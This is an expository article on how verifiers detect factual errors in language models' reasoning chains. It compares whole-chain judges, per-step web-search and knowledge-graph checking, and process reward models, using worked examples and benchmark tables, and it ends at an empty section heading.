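# Finding factual errors in language models' reasoning chains: checking the whole chain and checking each step

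## What counts as a factual error in a reasoning chain, and two ways to look for it

Large language models often write out intermediate statements before they answer a question. This sequence of statements is called a reasoning chain ("chain of thought" in much of the literature), and each unit of it, usually a sentence or a short paragraph, is a step. Reasoning models, which developers train to work at length before answering, write longer chains, called thinking traces, that include false starts, re-checks and corrections. Any of these chains can contain false statements. A verifier is a system that checks whether a chain or a step is correct. Researchers who build verifiers differ a good deal on what counts as an error and on how much of the chain a verifier should read at once.

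Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, the paper behind the REVEAL benchmark for verifiers, give a short example. The question is whether California or Texas has the bigger population, and the chain runs, in slightly different words:

1. Texas has 39.53 million people.
2. California has 39.24 million people.
3. So Texas has a bigger population than California.
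4. The answer is Texas.

The U.S. Census Bureau put the population of Texas at 31.7 million in July 2025 and that of California at 39.4 million. The Texas figure in step 1 is therefore too high by almost 8 million. It seems to be California's count from the 2020 census, which was 39,538,223. Step 2 is close enough that Jacovi and colleagues fault only the Texas figure. Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, since 39.53 is more than 39.24, but the answer is wrong because step 1 is false.

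A reasoning chain can include a false number and still reach the right answer. An invented chain for the same question might say that California has 52 million people and Texas has 31.7 million, so California is bigger. The answer is right, but the first step overstates California's population by more than 12 million, and someone who graded only the answer would miss the error.

A chain can contain a wrong step and still end in the right answer. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had human annotators check chains that models wrote from supplied documents and passages. Of the chains with at least one step that the text did not support, 49.5% still ended in the right answer. They picked these chains because automatic judges had disagreed about them, so the figure is not a rate for ordinary output. In *ProcessBench*, by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), experts checked solutions to mathematics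 problems. Among solutions with right final answers, they found a wrong step in 3.5% of those for grade-school problems and 51.8% of those for the hardest olympiad-level set. The models were open ones from 2024 and the errors were mostly in calculation and logic, so these percentages are out of date and do not carry over to facts about the world.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

A statement in a reasoning chain is true if it agrees with the world, and attributable if a given source supports it. An inference is valid if the statement follows from its premises, which are the earlier steps or given facts it relies on. Many researchers call the chain as a whole faithful if it reflects how the model really reached its answer.

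Checking a step for truth and checking it for attribution can give different results when the source is wrong or incomplete. If someone gave the model a document with a misprint that put Texas at 39.53 million, step 1 would be fully supported but false. More often in practice, a step is true but the search found nothing useful. Jacovi and colleagues took 40 steps that the retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs neither supported nor contradicted, and checked by hand whether they were true. Nineteen were false, so in this small sample a lack of support was a poor indicator that a step was false. For most of the other 21, the paragraph was relevant, but a reader needed further knowledge, such as which teams play in the Spanish football league, to see that it supported the step.

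Some systems treat the two as the same anyway. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a tool that checks a step with a web search and flags it as a factual error if the sources conflict or if there are none. The designers chose this to miss as few errors as possible, and they leave it to the user to check the flags. This is defensible when someone does check them, but otherwise many of the flags would probably be on statements that are true but obscure.

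Step 3 of the Texas chain is a valid inference, but it is also false, since Texas does not have more people than California. It could count as a second factual error or only as the first one carried forward. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as a factual error if at least one claim in it is incorrect or lacks support in established domain knowledge. Annotators judge each step independently, and repeating an earlier false claim counts as a new error. Drawing a valid conditional conclusion from a false premise does not, unless the step itself asserts something false. By that rule, step 3 is probably an error, but "if those figures are right, Texas is bigger" would not be.

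Their worked example is a question about blood flow in the leg veins on ultrasound, and the right answer is "monophasic". The first four of the seven steps in the model's chain contain no error. Step 5 describes the flow as triphasic, which is the pattern of arteries. Step 6 attributes this pattern to a made-up valve mechanism, and step 7 picks the option that matches "the triphasic pattern observed in the lower limb veins". Zhao and colleagues count three factual errors. Zheng and colleagues, who work on mathematics, would mark only the earliest wrong step, because they consider the correctness of later steps debatable. For example, if a solution has x = 2 where x should be 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but use the wrong value. Because the two conventions count errors differently, error rates from the two kinds of dataset are not comparable.

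In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) call a chain faithful when it reflects the intermediate information that the model relied on. They suggest testing this by changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes. If someone corrected the Texas figure to 31.7 million and the model still answered "Texas", the figures probably didn't produce the answer. Faithfulness is separate from factual accuracy, because a model can rely on false statements and can write true ones that it doesn't use.

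Papers use these terms differently. Pham and colleagues call a step "faithful" if the supplied text supports or entails it, and use "process faithfulness" for the other meaning. In *LSR-Ben*, a benchmark of scientific and logical reasoning, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use "factual error" only for a step that contradicts the information in the question (John lives in New York, and the step puts him in London). They call a statement that is false about the world a "knowledge-based error". Knowledge-based errors made up 12.1% of all errors in their data, 43.5% in biology and none in four of the five kinds of logic problem, so an overall score on such a benchmark mostly reflects other kinds of error.

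The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) distinguishes ungrounded, invalid and false steps using the statement that Albert Einstein died in 1965. He died in 1955, so the step is false regardless of what the question or earlier steps contain. It is also ungrounded if the question gives the correct date, and invalid if earlier steps state that he was born in 1879 and died at 76. If neither the question nor the earlier steps contain this information, a verifier needs knowledge from another source to detect the error.

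The following sections cover truth and attribution. They cover validity only where it affects these two, which happens mostly when valid inferences spread false facts through a chain.

### How much the verifier reads, and how fine a verdict it returns

People usually describe the choice as "the whole chain or step by step", which covers both how much text the verifier gets and whether it returns one verdict or many. Four combinations of these are in use.

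A verifier can read the whole chain and return a single verdict. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) uses an LLM judge, a language model prompted to act as a verifier, which reads the problem and the complete chain and gives one factuality score from 1 to 5. A 5 means that all statements are accurate and grounded in the problem, and a 3 means that there are some factual errors or unsupported claims. The prompt tells the judge to check every step, but the judge returns only the overall score. The Texas chain might get a 2 or a 3, and the score would not show which number was wrong.

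A judge can also read the whole chain and label each step. In one of the set-ups that Pham and colleagues tested, the judge gets the source text, the question and the full chain, and marks all the steps in a single pass. Zhao and colleagues began labelling their medical chains the same way. They gave a GPT model the question, the correct answer and the whole chain, and told it to evaluate each step by itself. Two graduate students then checked a large part of its labels. So a judgement "on each step independently" can come from a judge that has seen the whole chain, including its conclusion. A common variant asks only for the number of the first wrong step, which is 1 for the Texas chain.

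In the next arrangement, the verifier reads the chain so far and scores the newest step. This suits process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a chain, and it can run while the chain is still being written. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) gives an example from mathematics. The model produces a score after every step, the chain up to that point counts as valid if the score is at least 0.5, and the first score below 0.5 marks the error. With scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.4, the error would be at step 3. The verifier scores each step without seeing later ones, so if step 5 contradicts step 2, the score for step 2 stays the same unless someone runs the verifier again.

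Finally, a verifier can check one step given only its premises or some evidence. The web-search tool in *When the Chain Breaks* does this by breaking the step into small queries and comparing it with the search results. The census figures are enough for it to reject the first Texas step. A verifier that gets step 3 with steps 1 and 2 as premises will pass it, which is correct if it is checking whether step 3 follows from them. The drawback of seeing so little of the chain is that steps depend on each other for meaning. Jacovi and colleagues automatically rewrote steps so that each could stand alone, but one of the 40 they examined by hand still could not, because "Brown" had not been changed to "Jaylen Brown".

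In the strict sense, whole-chain checking means that a judge reads the whole chain once and gives one verdict. In step-level checking, each step gets its own verdict. A single pass that labels every step is therefore whole-chain in its input and step-level in its output. If a judge that gives one verdict does worse than a judge that takes the steps one at a time, the cause could be the amount of text or the form of the answer. Pham and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by keeping the step labels and changing only whether the judge gets the later steps.

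### Measuring a verifier

Suppose a verifier checks 100 steps, of which 10 are faulty and 90 are sound. It flags 8 of the faulty steps and 9 of the sound ones. Its detection rate, the share of faulty steps that it flags, is 80%. Its false alarm rate, the share of sound steps that it flags, is 10%. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is only 47% (8 out of 17), because there are so many more sound steps than faulty ones.

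Accuracy is a poor guide here because this verifier gets 89 of 100 steps right, while one that never flags anything gets 90. Researchers therefore often report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, which is low if either is low. This verifier's F1 is 0.59 for the faulty steps and 0.94 for the sound ones. The average of the two scores, called macro-F1, gives the rare class as much weight as the common one.

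| | Flags 8 faulty and 9 sound steps | Flags nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80% | 0% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 89% | 90% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.76 | 0.47 |

Real detectors can perform much worse than the invented one. On one set of medical questions, the detector of Zhao and colleagues flagged 86% of the faulty steps that a small Qwen model had written, but only half of the steps it flagged were faulty. Since 36% of all the steps were faulty, this means it also flagged nearly half of the sound ones.

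Naming the first wrong step is a stricter test than noticing that a chain is faulty. For example, suppose a verifier checks 10 faulty chains and 10 sound ones. It accepts 9 of the sound chains as sound. Among the faulty chains, it names the right step in 6, too early a step in 2 and too late a step in 1, and it judges the last chain sound. It therefore detects 90% of the faulty chains, with a false alarm rate of 10% and a macro-F1 of 0.90, but its accuracy at naming the first wrong step is only 60%. Zheng and colleagues take the harmonic mean of that 60% and the 90% on sound chains, which is 0.72, and call it F1. This differs from the usual F1, and the shared name has caused confusion. *MPBench* (2025), a benchmark with images as well as text, describes their metric as an F1 on the faulty class, then averages two ordinary F1 scores with equal weights, which is macro-F1 under another name.

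The kind of mistake a verifier makes matters as well as the total. For faulty chains only, Sun and colleagues counted how often a verifier flagged a step before the first wrong one and how often it missed the wrong one. GPT-5.5, with its slow-thinking mode off, flagged a step too early in 41.7% of these chains and missed the wrong one in 18.1%, so it was exactly right in about 40%. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model trained on mathematics, was too early in 16.6% and missed the wrong step in 56.7%, so it was exactly right in about 27%. The gap in misses was wider for statements that were false about the world, of which GPT-5.5 missed 15.5% and the process reward model missed 72.5%.

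## Checking each step against outside evidence

A verifier that relies only on what it learned in training may pass a false statement because it never learned the relevant fact. Other systems look facts up, and they mostly follow the same six stages. They split the chain into steps or single claims, select those that contain a checkable fact, rewrite each so that it makes sense on its own, retrieve evidence, compare the claim with the evidence, and return "supported", "contradicted" or "not found".

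The procedure comes from work on checking ordinary long answers, such as biographies. FActScore (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits an answer into "atomic facts" and checks each one against a source. FacTool (2023) and SAFE (2024) use a search engine to find the evidence. Reasoning chains are harder to check this way because they also contain plans, guesses and inferences, and because a false claim in one step can determine what the model writes next, whereas a wrong birth date in a biography usually doesn't affect the other facts.

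### One claim through the six stages

*CheckRLM* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about when the director of the film *Slap Her... She's French* was born. Melanie Mayron directed it, and she was born on October 20, 1952. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from 2025, had no documents to work from. It wrote that the film is a 1975 comedy, that "the director is indeed Jim Abrahams", and that he was born on February 25, 1940. This section follows the claim about the director.

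Splitting is easy here because the sentence contains only one claim. If the model had written "Melanie Mayron's 1975 comedy", the phrase would contain a true claim and a false one (the film is from 2002), and a verifier that found support for the true claim might accept both. Checking smaller pieces avoids this problem but requires more searches. Xu and colleagues check one paragraph at a time because they think checking every sentence would interrupt the reasoning too often.

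The next stage removes text that makes no checkable claim, such as "I should figure out who the director of that movie is". Such text is common in thinking traces. In the test data for *When the Chain Breaks*, only 1,171 of 2,030 sentences had a checkable claim. Guesses are harder to sort. In another run on the film question, QwQ-32B suggested that the director might be "someone like David Zucker", and the model that extracts claims left this out. Omitting a guess can cause problems if the reasoning model later treats it as fact. On a baseball question in the user study of *When the Chain Breaks*, DeepSeek-R1 introduced a statistic with "but I'm not sure" and then used it as an established fact.

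For the claim to stand alone, "the director" has to become "the director of *Slap Her... She's French*". The same chain also mentions the *Airplane!* films. If the rewriting model picked the wrong film, the claim would become "Jim Abrahams directed *Airplane!*", which is true (he was one of three directors), and the check would miss the error. Giving the rewriting model more of the chain makes this mistake possible, but giving it less can leave out context it needs. Xu and colleagues supply only the question and the current paragraph, to keep out noise from earlier steps, so their extractor can't tell who "he" is if the name appeared two paragraphs earlier.

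Retrieval works for this claim because a plain search with the question found two passages that name Mayron as the director. The search found nothing on her date of birth, so a claim about that would have been marked "not found".

Comparing a step with a passage takes some judgement, even when the passage is the right one. "Directed by Melanie Mayron" contradicts "directed by Jim Abrahams" only if the film had a single director, which the verifier has to assume. A passage can also be about a related but different subject. One retrieved passage gives a birth year, 1983, but it is that of Jane McGregor, an actress in the film.

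The verdict should be "contradicted". If the search had returned only pages about Abrahams's other films, the verdict would be "not found", and a system with only two verdicts would have to count the claim as true or false anyway. Correct verdicts on every step don't guarantee that the chain is sound. If the model had given Abrahams's real date of birth, that step would be marked "supported", but the final answer would still be wrong.

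### Searching the web for each sentence

*When the Chain Breaks* applies the procedure to finished thinking traces. GPT-5 picks out the sentences with checkable claims. Loki, an open-source fact-checking tool, turns each claim into search queries and sorts the results by whether they support the claim, refute it or have no bearing on it. A separate branch looks for logical errors by translating a step and its premises into formulas and using a solver to test whether the step follows from the premises.

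Annotators first marked the faulty sentences in 13 traces from DeltaBench, a benchmark of long reasoning chains. The designers then tested the system on these traces and compared it with GPT-5, which had no search and was given a simple prompt to answer yes or no for each sentence. The figures are averages over the traces.

| | Detection rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search and logic solver | 80% | 31% | 0.39 |
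| GPT-5 with a yes-or-no prompt | 66% | 43% | 0.47 |

The full system found more of the errors, as its designers intended, but more than two thirds of its flags were wrong and its F1 was lower. A second GPT-5 prompt, adapted from one that judges whole sections, found almost no errors. These figures combine factual and logical errors, so they don't show how well the web search worked by itself. The sample was also small, at thirteen traces, and the results varied a lot between them. On two traces, the system found every faulty sentence, but fewer than one in ten of its flags were right.

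The system also flags steps that rely on a flagged step, so one mistake can spread. These inherited flags made up 44% of its false alarms. One mathematical trace contained the correct claim that any sum of consecutive integers is the difference of two triangular numbers (1, 3, 6, 10 and so on). For example, 3 + 4 = 10 − 3. The search found a related but not equivalent claim, Loki treated it as a refutation, and the system flagged 18 steps in a row. A near-match about a person or a place could cause the same problem.

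The interface lets users trace a run of flags like this back to one bad verdict, which makes the run less of a problem. It also shows the evidence for each factual flag. In the study with 16 users, people could diagnose plain factual errors immediately from this evidence, but subtle logical errors took them longer. Gathering the evidence is slow because each checkable sentence needs its own searches and DeltaBench traces often have more than 100 steps. The designers list this delay as a limitation.

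### Correcting claims while the model reasons

Xu and colleagues check the chain while the reasoning model is still writing it. Their system stops the model after a paragraph, and a second model extracts the factual claims that bear on the question. The system searches for each claim and for the original question, and keeps the top three documents from each search. The second model then rewrites the paragraph, with instructions to change only what the documents show to be wrong and to leave the text alone if the documents are irrelevant. The reasoning model continues from the corrected version, and the cycle can repeat up to ten times.

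For the film question, the first paragraph dated the film to the 1980s and tentatively named David Zucker. The correction replaced these with 2002 and Melanie Mayron. QwQ-32B then wrote that Mayron was born on July 21, 1968, which was also wrong. The next search found her real date of birth, and the final answer was right.

Xu and colleagues also tried the same check on finished chains. The table gives results for 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, with QwQ-32B as the reasoning model and Llama-3.3-70B as the checking model. Answer F1 measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer. It doesn't directly measure how many errors a verifier catches. In plain retrieval, the model gets documents once, before it starts reasoning. In Search-o1, an earlier system, the reasoning model runs searches as it reasons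 and adds condensed results to its chain.

| Method | Tokens | Seconds | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents, no check | 911 | 1.8 | 34.6 |
| Plain retrieval | 1,684 | 4.0 | 46.4 |
| Search-o1 | 2,009 | 3.9 | 71.4 |
| Check after the chain is finished | 1,487 | 2.9 | 60.2 |
| Check during reasoning | 1,364 | 3.3 | 73.4 |

Checking during reasoning beat checking afterwards by 13 points, and the film question suggests why. The searches used the question and the claims in the chain. When the check came at the end, those claims were all about Abrahams. The check replaced Abrahams with Mayron but had no document with her date of birth, and the model answered "1965". When the correction came earlier, the model then wrote a claim about Mayron, which had the wrong date but gave the search the right name. Checking late therefore missed the chance to stop the error from spreading and also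 led to searches about the wrong person.

On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that each need a single fact, the gap was 1.7 points with Llama as the checking model and 9.7 points with the smaller Qwen2.5-14B. The Llama result fits the expectation that the gap is smaller when a question needs only one fact, but the Qwen result shows that the number of facts needed is not the whole explanation.

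The system beat Search-o1 by 2 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and by 6.3 on MuSiQue, a harder dataset of the same kind. Checking during reasoning used about 50% more tokens and took 83% longer than not checking. Using a smaller checking model, Qwen2.5-14B, reduced usage to 1,083 tokens and the time to 2.0 seconds, with a score of 65.5. Training that model on about 5,300 pairs of better and worse extractions and corrections raised the score to 71.2.

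All of these scores measure final answers, so they give neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate. Part of the gain probably comes from having documents at all, not from catching errors. In the film example, the correction model added Mayron's name to a paragraph from which the extractor had taken no claim about the director. The model is instructed not to add information from the documents, but Xu and colleagues observe that it sometimes does, and that this helps. Supplying the next fact is useful to someone who wants the right answer, but it makes the scores weak evidence of how well the system finds false statements.

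### Checking against documents the model was given

When a system retrieves its own evidence, a failed search can look like a faulty step. Pham and colleagues avoid this problem in GRACE by giving the model the documents before it reasons and judging each step against the same documents. They point out that in REVEAL, where the evidence was retrieved after the chain was written, an "unsupported" label may result from a failed search.

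Ten models generated 160,000 chains with more than 640,000 steps, and three LLM judges labelled every step. The training set has 6,915 chains, taken from those on which the judges largely agreed. People labelled the test set of 437 chains and 2,044 steps. These annotators agreed closely on whether a step was supported, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

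Half of the benchmark, called Grounding, uses questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. To illustrate its four error types, suppose the documents put the population of Texas at 31.7 million and that of California at 39.4 million.

- A contradiction would be a step that gives Texas 25 million.
- A confusion would be a step that gives Texas the 39.4 million that belongs to California.
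- Evidence neglect would be a step that claims the documents don't give a figure for Texas.
- A groundedness violation would be a step that adds the population of Florida from memory.

The Florida figure may be accurate, but it still counts as an error because GRACE measures attribution, not truth. Groundedness violations were the most common type, at 46% of the errors in this half. The other half, Inference, uses logic questions from exams. Its four error types are reversing a logical or causal relation, misreading an argument, breaking a stated rule, and claiming more than the premises support.

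These are some of the F1 scores for telling supported steps from unsupported ones on the two Grounding datasets.

| Judge | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.5 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.1 | 80.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 75.5 | 83.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.6 | 81.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.4 | 55.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on GRACE | 75.7 | 79.1 |

The large models score similarly, and a small model scores almost as well after training. The ranking may be skewed, though, because the test chains are ones on which a Gemma 4 model and two Qwen3.5 models had disagreed, which probably makes the set harder for those two families than for GPT or Gemini. Naming the type of error was harder than detecting it. On MuSiQue, GPT-5.4 scored only 53.5 at naming the type, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.6.

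A description of the error types also helped the judges find errors. Without it, Gemma 4 fell from 77.3 to 69.9 on the Grounding half and Qwen3.5-27B from 74.7 to 72.1. These judges all saw the complete chain. Hiding the later steps lowered Gemma's score and made little difference to Qwen's, so the results don't show that one arrangement is best for every model.

Even with the right documents in the prompt, the best judges make a fair number of mistakes on these deliberately hard cases, so better retrieval alone would not fix the comparison stage.

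### Checking against a database of facts

A verifier can match each step with an entry in a knowledge graph instead of reading passages. A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as triples, each made up of two entities and the relation between them. *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2024) does this with Freebase, which has about 126 million triples. For example, a sound chain answering "Who is Justin Bieber's brother?" would use two triples, one stating that Justin is the child of Jeremy Bieber and the other that Jeremy is the father of Jaxon Bieber.

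The method needs chains in a set format, so the prompt includes examples of it. For each step, the system looks for the triple that fits best and computes a score:

score = (similarity of meaning + match of the first name + match of the second name) / 3

Each name match is scored from 0 to 1. If any step's best score is below 0.7, the system classifies the chain as containing a factual error. Otherwise, it checks whether the triples link up in order and whether the answer is right.

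Suppose a step names Justin Bieber and a person who appears in no relevant triple. With a similarity of 0.8 and name matches of 1 and 0, the score is 0.6 and the step fails. Now suppose the model writes that Jeremy Bieber is Justin's brother. A triple in the graph connects the two names, so both name matches are 1, and a similarity of just 0.1 brings the score to 0.7. This false step would almost certainly pass, because the score measures how closely a step resembles a stored fact and gives two thirds of the weight to the names. The later tests might catch the error, but they use the matched triple instead of what the model wrote.

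Nguyen and colleagues had two experts assess 100 ChatGPT answers to questions from ComplexWebQuestions. The method caught 96% of the chains the experts considered faulty and wrongly rejected 16% of the sound ones. These percentages are for whole chains, which could be faulty because of steps out of order or a wrong answer as well as factual errors, so they don't measure how often the method is right when it flags a single step.

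On the same dataset, ChatGPT scored 49.9 for its answers and 37.1 for valid reasoning. On a second dataset, GrailQA, the scores were 23.7 and 4.2. The experts didn't look at GrailQA, so it is hard to know how much of the low reasoning score came from bad reasoning and how much from poor matching or missing triples. The models were from 2023, and their scores are only of historical interest now, but the difficulties with matching and with gaps in the database don't depend on which model wrote the chain.

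The method works only for facts that fit the format of one triple per step, although a sentence can contain several relations. Nguyen and colleagues also assumed that the graph was complete, so a fact missing from it counts as false.

### When the search finds nothing

Unless the database is complete, a search may find no evidence for a claim because the claim is false, because it is true but obscure, because the query was badly worded, or because the right page is missing from the collection. About half of the unsupported steps that Jacovi and colleagues checked by hand were false.

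When a source doesn't mention a claim, how much that counts against the claim depends on how complete the source is. If a register lists all of Jeremy Bieber's children, a person's absence from it is good evidence that they are not his child. If a news article mentions two of his children, a person's absence from it is hardly any evidence that they are not another.

An invented example shows what is at stake. Suppose a verifier checks 100 claims, of which 30 are false and 70 are true.

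- Of the false claims, the search contradicts 16, finds nothing on 12 and wrongly supports 2.
- Of the true claims, it supports 55, finds nothing on 12 and wrongly contradicts 3.

The verifier can flag the 24 claims that have no evidence, accept them, or send them to a person. The last row shows the results if the person judges all 24 correctly.

| Claims with no evidence | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Precision |
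|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as false | 93% | 21% | 65% |
| Passed as true | 53% | 4% | 84% |
| Checked by a person | 93% | 4% | 90% |

The search is the same in every row, so a detection rate of 93% alone doesn't show whether the method found good evidence or simply flagged every claim for which it found none. In the example, half of the claims with no evidence are false. But if nearly every claim in a chain were true, nearly every claim with no evidence would also be true, and flagging them all would produce mostly false alarms.

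Like *When the Chain Breaks*, Nguyen and colleagues' method counts steps with no evidence as errors. But no user reviews its verdicts, so any gap in the graph can make it label a sound chain as faulty. GRACE also defines steps with no evidence as errors.

Xu and colleagues leave the text unchanged when the search finds nothing relevant. This avoids replacing true statements for lack of evidence, but false statements about obscure subjects stay in the chain, and the model continues to reason from them. They also tried a version in which the correction model added a summary of what it had retrieved. When it had retrieved nothing useful, the summary tended to mention that. The reasoning model sometimes treated this as a sign that the question had no answer and stopped looking for one. With the summaries, answer F1 fell by about 2 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 1.5 on SimpleQA, and hardly changed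 on the other three datasets.

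## Scoring each step with a trained model

Searching for evidence at every step takes time, and the verdict depends on whether the search finds the right page. A process reward model can check steps without searching. It is a language model trained on chains whose steps are labeled correct or incorrect, and it gives each step of a new chain a score between 0 and 1. An outcome reward model instead gives one score to the whole chain. Most process reward models were developed for mathematics, and they are much weaker on facts about the world.

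### What goes in and what comes out

*Med-PRM* (Yun, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design. The model receives the question and the chain, with a marker after each step. At each marker, it estimates how likely a plus sign (correct) and a minus sign (incorrect) are to come next. The step's score is the plus sign's share of their combined probability, so if the plus sign is four times as likely as the minus sign, the step scores 0.8. Later steps don't affect a step's score, even if the chain is already finished.

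Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

loss = −Σ [y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

Here r is the step's score, y is its label (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect), and the sum runs over all the steps. Suppose the false step that gives Texas 39.53 million people is labelled 0. A score of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the loss, but a score of 0.1 adds only 0.1. Over many examples, the model learns to give low scores to steps like the ones labelled incorrect. If steps with false facts are labelled correct, the model will probably learn to give such steps high scores.

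### Three sources of labels

People can label the steps, as they did for PRM800K, a well-known set of solutions to mathematics problems. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that PRM800K's labels are about 80% accurate. For specialist facts, the annotators have to know the field. For *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind ProcessBench), 86 physicians checked medical chains. Where two physicians labelled the same chains independently, they agreed on 84.7% of the steps.

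Language models had planted errors of chosen types in correct chains, so each step already had a provisional label before the physicians' review. Training the scorer on the reviewed labels instead of the provisional ones raised the share of faulty steps it found from 70.1% to 76.7% and lowered the share of sound chains with a false alarm from 5.6% to 2.1%.

A stronger model can do the labelling instead. To train VersaPRM, Zeng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B find the first bad step, if any, in chains that Llama-3.1-8B had written for college-level questions in 14 subjects. They labelled the earlier steps correct and the bad step incorrect, and discarded the steps after it. They checked 90 chains by hand and agreed with 83% of the model's "sound" verdicts and 70% of its "faulty" ones.

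The labelling model's prompt contained the right answer and definitions of good and bad steps. Without these, agreement on the chains that were first labelled sound fell from 83% to 7%. The definitions also count a step as bad if it is hard to verify, so a true but obscure statement can be labelled "incorrect", as it can in the search systems that flag every claim that lacks evidence.

The third method, repeated completion, needs only the right final answer. A model continues the chain from a given step several times, and the step's label depends on how those continuations end:

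- The soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer.
- The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, and 0 otherwise.

The method became popular in mathematics because no one has to read the steps. But it needs a lot of computing, since a nine-step chain with ten continuations per step requires generating 90 continuations.

### Why repeated completion can miss a false statement

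One chain in MedPRMBench concerns a patient with an immature teratoma, a kind of tumour. Step 5 gives an invented result for AFP, a protein that some tumours release into the blood. Steps 8 and 9 repeat the result, but the chain still ends in the right diagnosis.

Suppose a model continues this chain ten times from step 5. If the other findings are enough to identify the tumour, nine of the ten continuations might reach the right diagnosis despite the invented laboratory result. Step 5 then gets a soft label of 0.9 and a hard label of 1, and a scorer trained on such labels learns to score invented results like this one as good steps.

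More continuations would not fix this. They would give a more precise estimate of the chance of reaching the right answer, but the false statement hardly changes that chance. Looking for a drop in score from one step to the next would not help either, because step 4 would probably also score about 0.9. The method works better on the Texas chain, where the false figure leads most continuations to the wrong state and so gets a low score.

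Sound steps can also get bad labels. Suppose a question is so hard that each continuation has only a 5% chance of ending correctly, even from a sound step. The soft label will then average 0.05, and the hard label will be 0 whenever all ten continuations fail, which happens about 60% of the time (0.95^10).

Yun and colleagues compared three kinds of label with the judgements of medical experts on 180 steps. They called a question hard if Llama-3.1-8B got it right less than 10% of the time. The table gives the labels' correlations with the experts' judgements, where 1 is a perfect match.

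| Label | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model with medical documents and the right answer | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Repeated completion, soft | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Repeated completion, hard | 0.70 | 0.31 |

The steps came from only six questions, so the exact values are uncertain, but the arithmetic does predict the fall on hard questions. In one of the paper's examples, about a patient with a thyroid disorder, steps 1 and 2 are sound and step 5 gives a false cause for the eye symptoms. The chain ends in the wrong answer, and repeated completion gives low scores to the sound steps too.

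### Finding the first error in mathematics

MedPRMBench compares small open scorers on ProcessBench. The ProcessBench score combines accuracy at identifying the first wrong step with accuracy on error-free solutions. The table gives some of the results, averaged over the four sets of problems.

| Scorer | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.1 |
| Pure-PRM-7B | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 56.5 |
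| Qwen3-8B, trained on MedPRMBench | 55.3 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 31.5 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 26.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, before that training | 10.8 |

The PRM800K scorer, trained on human labels, did much better than Math-Shepherd, whose training labels came from repeatedly completing solutions. The two scorers started from different language models, so the difference in labels may not explain the whole gap.

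The medical scorer's result is surprising because its training as a scorer included no labelled mathematics. However, it detected only 53.1% of the faulty steps on ProcessBench and 24.7% on PRMBench, both of which are mathematics-based tests.

### From mathematics to facts

Scorers trained on mathematics transfer poorly to checking facts. The best one that Zheng, Wang and colleagues tested on their medical chains found only 31.7% of the faulty steps. Sun and colleagues found that a much larger mathematics scorer missed 72.5% of factually false statements.

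Zeng and colleagues tested whether step scores improve final answers. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer each question 16 times, then compared a simple majority vote with one that weighted each chain by its lowest step score. Weighting with a mathematics scorer from the Qwen family raised accuracy by 4.8 points in mathematics and 2.9 in physics, but by less than half a point in law, history and philosophy.

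How well a scorer judges facts seems to depend on both its training data and the underlying model's knowledge. Zeng and colleagues trained one scorer on mathematics questions and another on the same number of questions from all subjects. The second did better, even in mathematics. A version of VersaPRM built on a mathematics-focused Qwen model did worse than the one built on Llama, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to the Qwen model's weaker general knowledge.

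On legal questions, weighting the vote with VersaPRM's scores gave a 7.9% gain over plain voting, compared with 1.3% for the Qwen mathematics scorer. VersaPRM is therefore better at ranking these chains, but the gain doesn't measure how many false legal statements it finds, since a scorer can improve a vote by recognising chains that are likely to reach the right answer.

An older system tried to separate factual errors from other kinds. Li, Luo and Du (2024), in *FG-PRM*, trained six scorers, one for each type of error in a solution to a mathematics problem:

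- a conflict with the information in the question
- a conflict with an earlier step
- a failure to follow the instructions
- a wrong calculation
- a contradiction of a known fact
- an invented claim that no one can verify

Li and colleagues used Llama-3-70B to insert the errors, producing 12,000 examples for each of the two problem sets. In detecting conflicts with earlier steps, the specialised scorer had an F1 of 0.55, compared with 0.46 for an ordinary process reward model. But for the two types of factual error, prompting GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku worked better than using the trained scorers. Li and colleagues attribute this to those models' size and greater knowledge. All of these models are now old, but the result fits what Zeng and colleagues found about Qwen.

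### Giving the scorer documents

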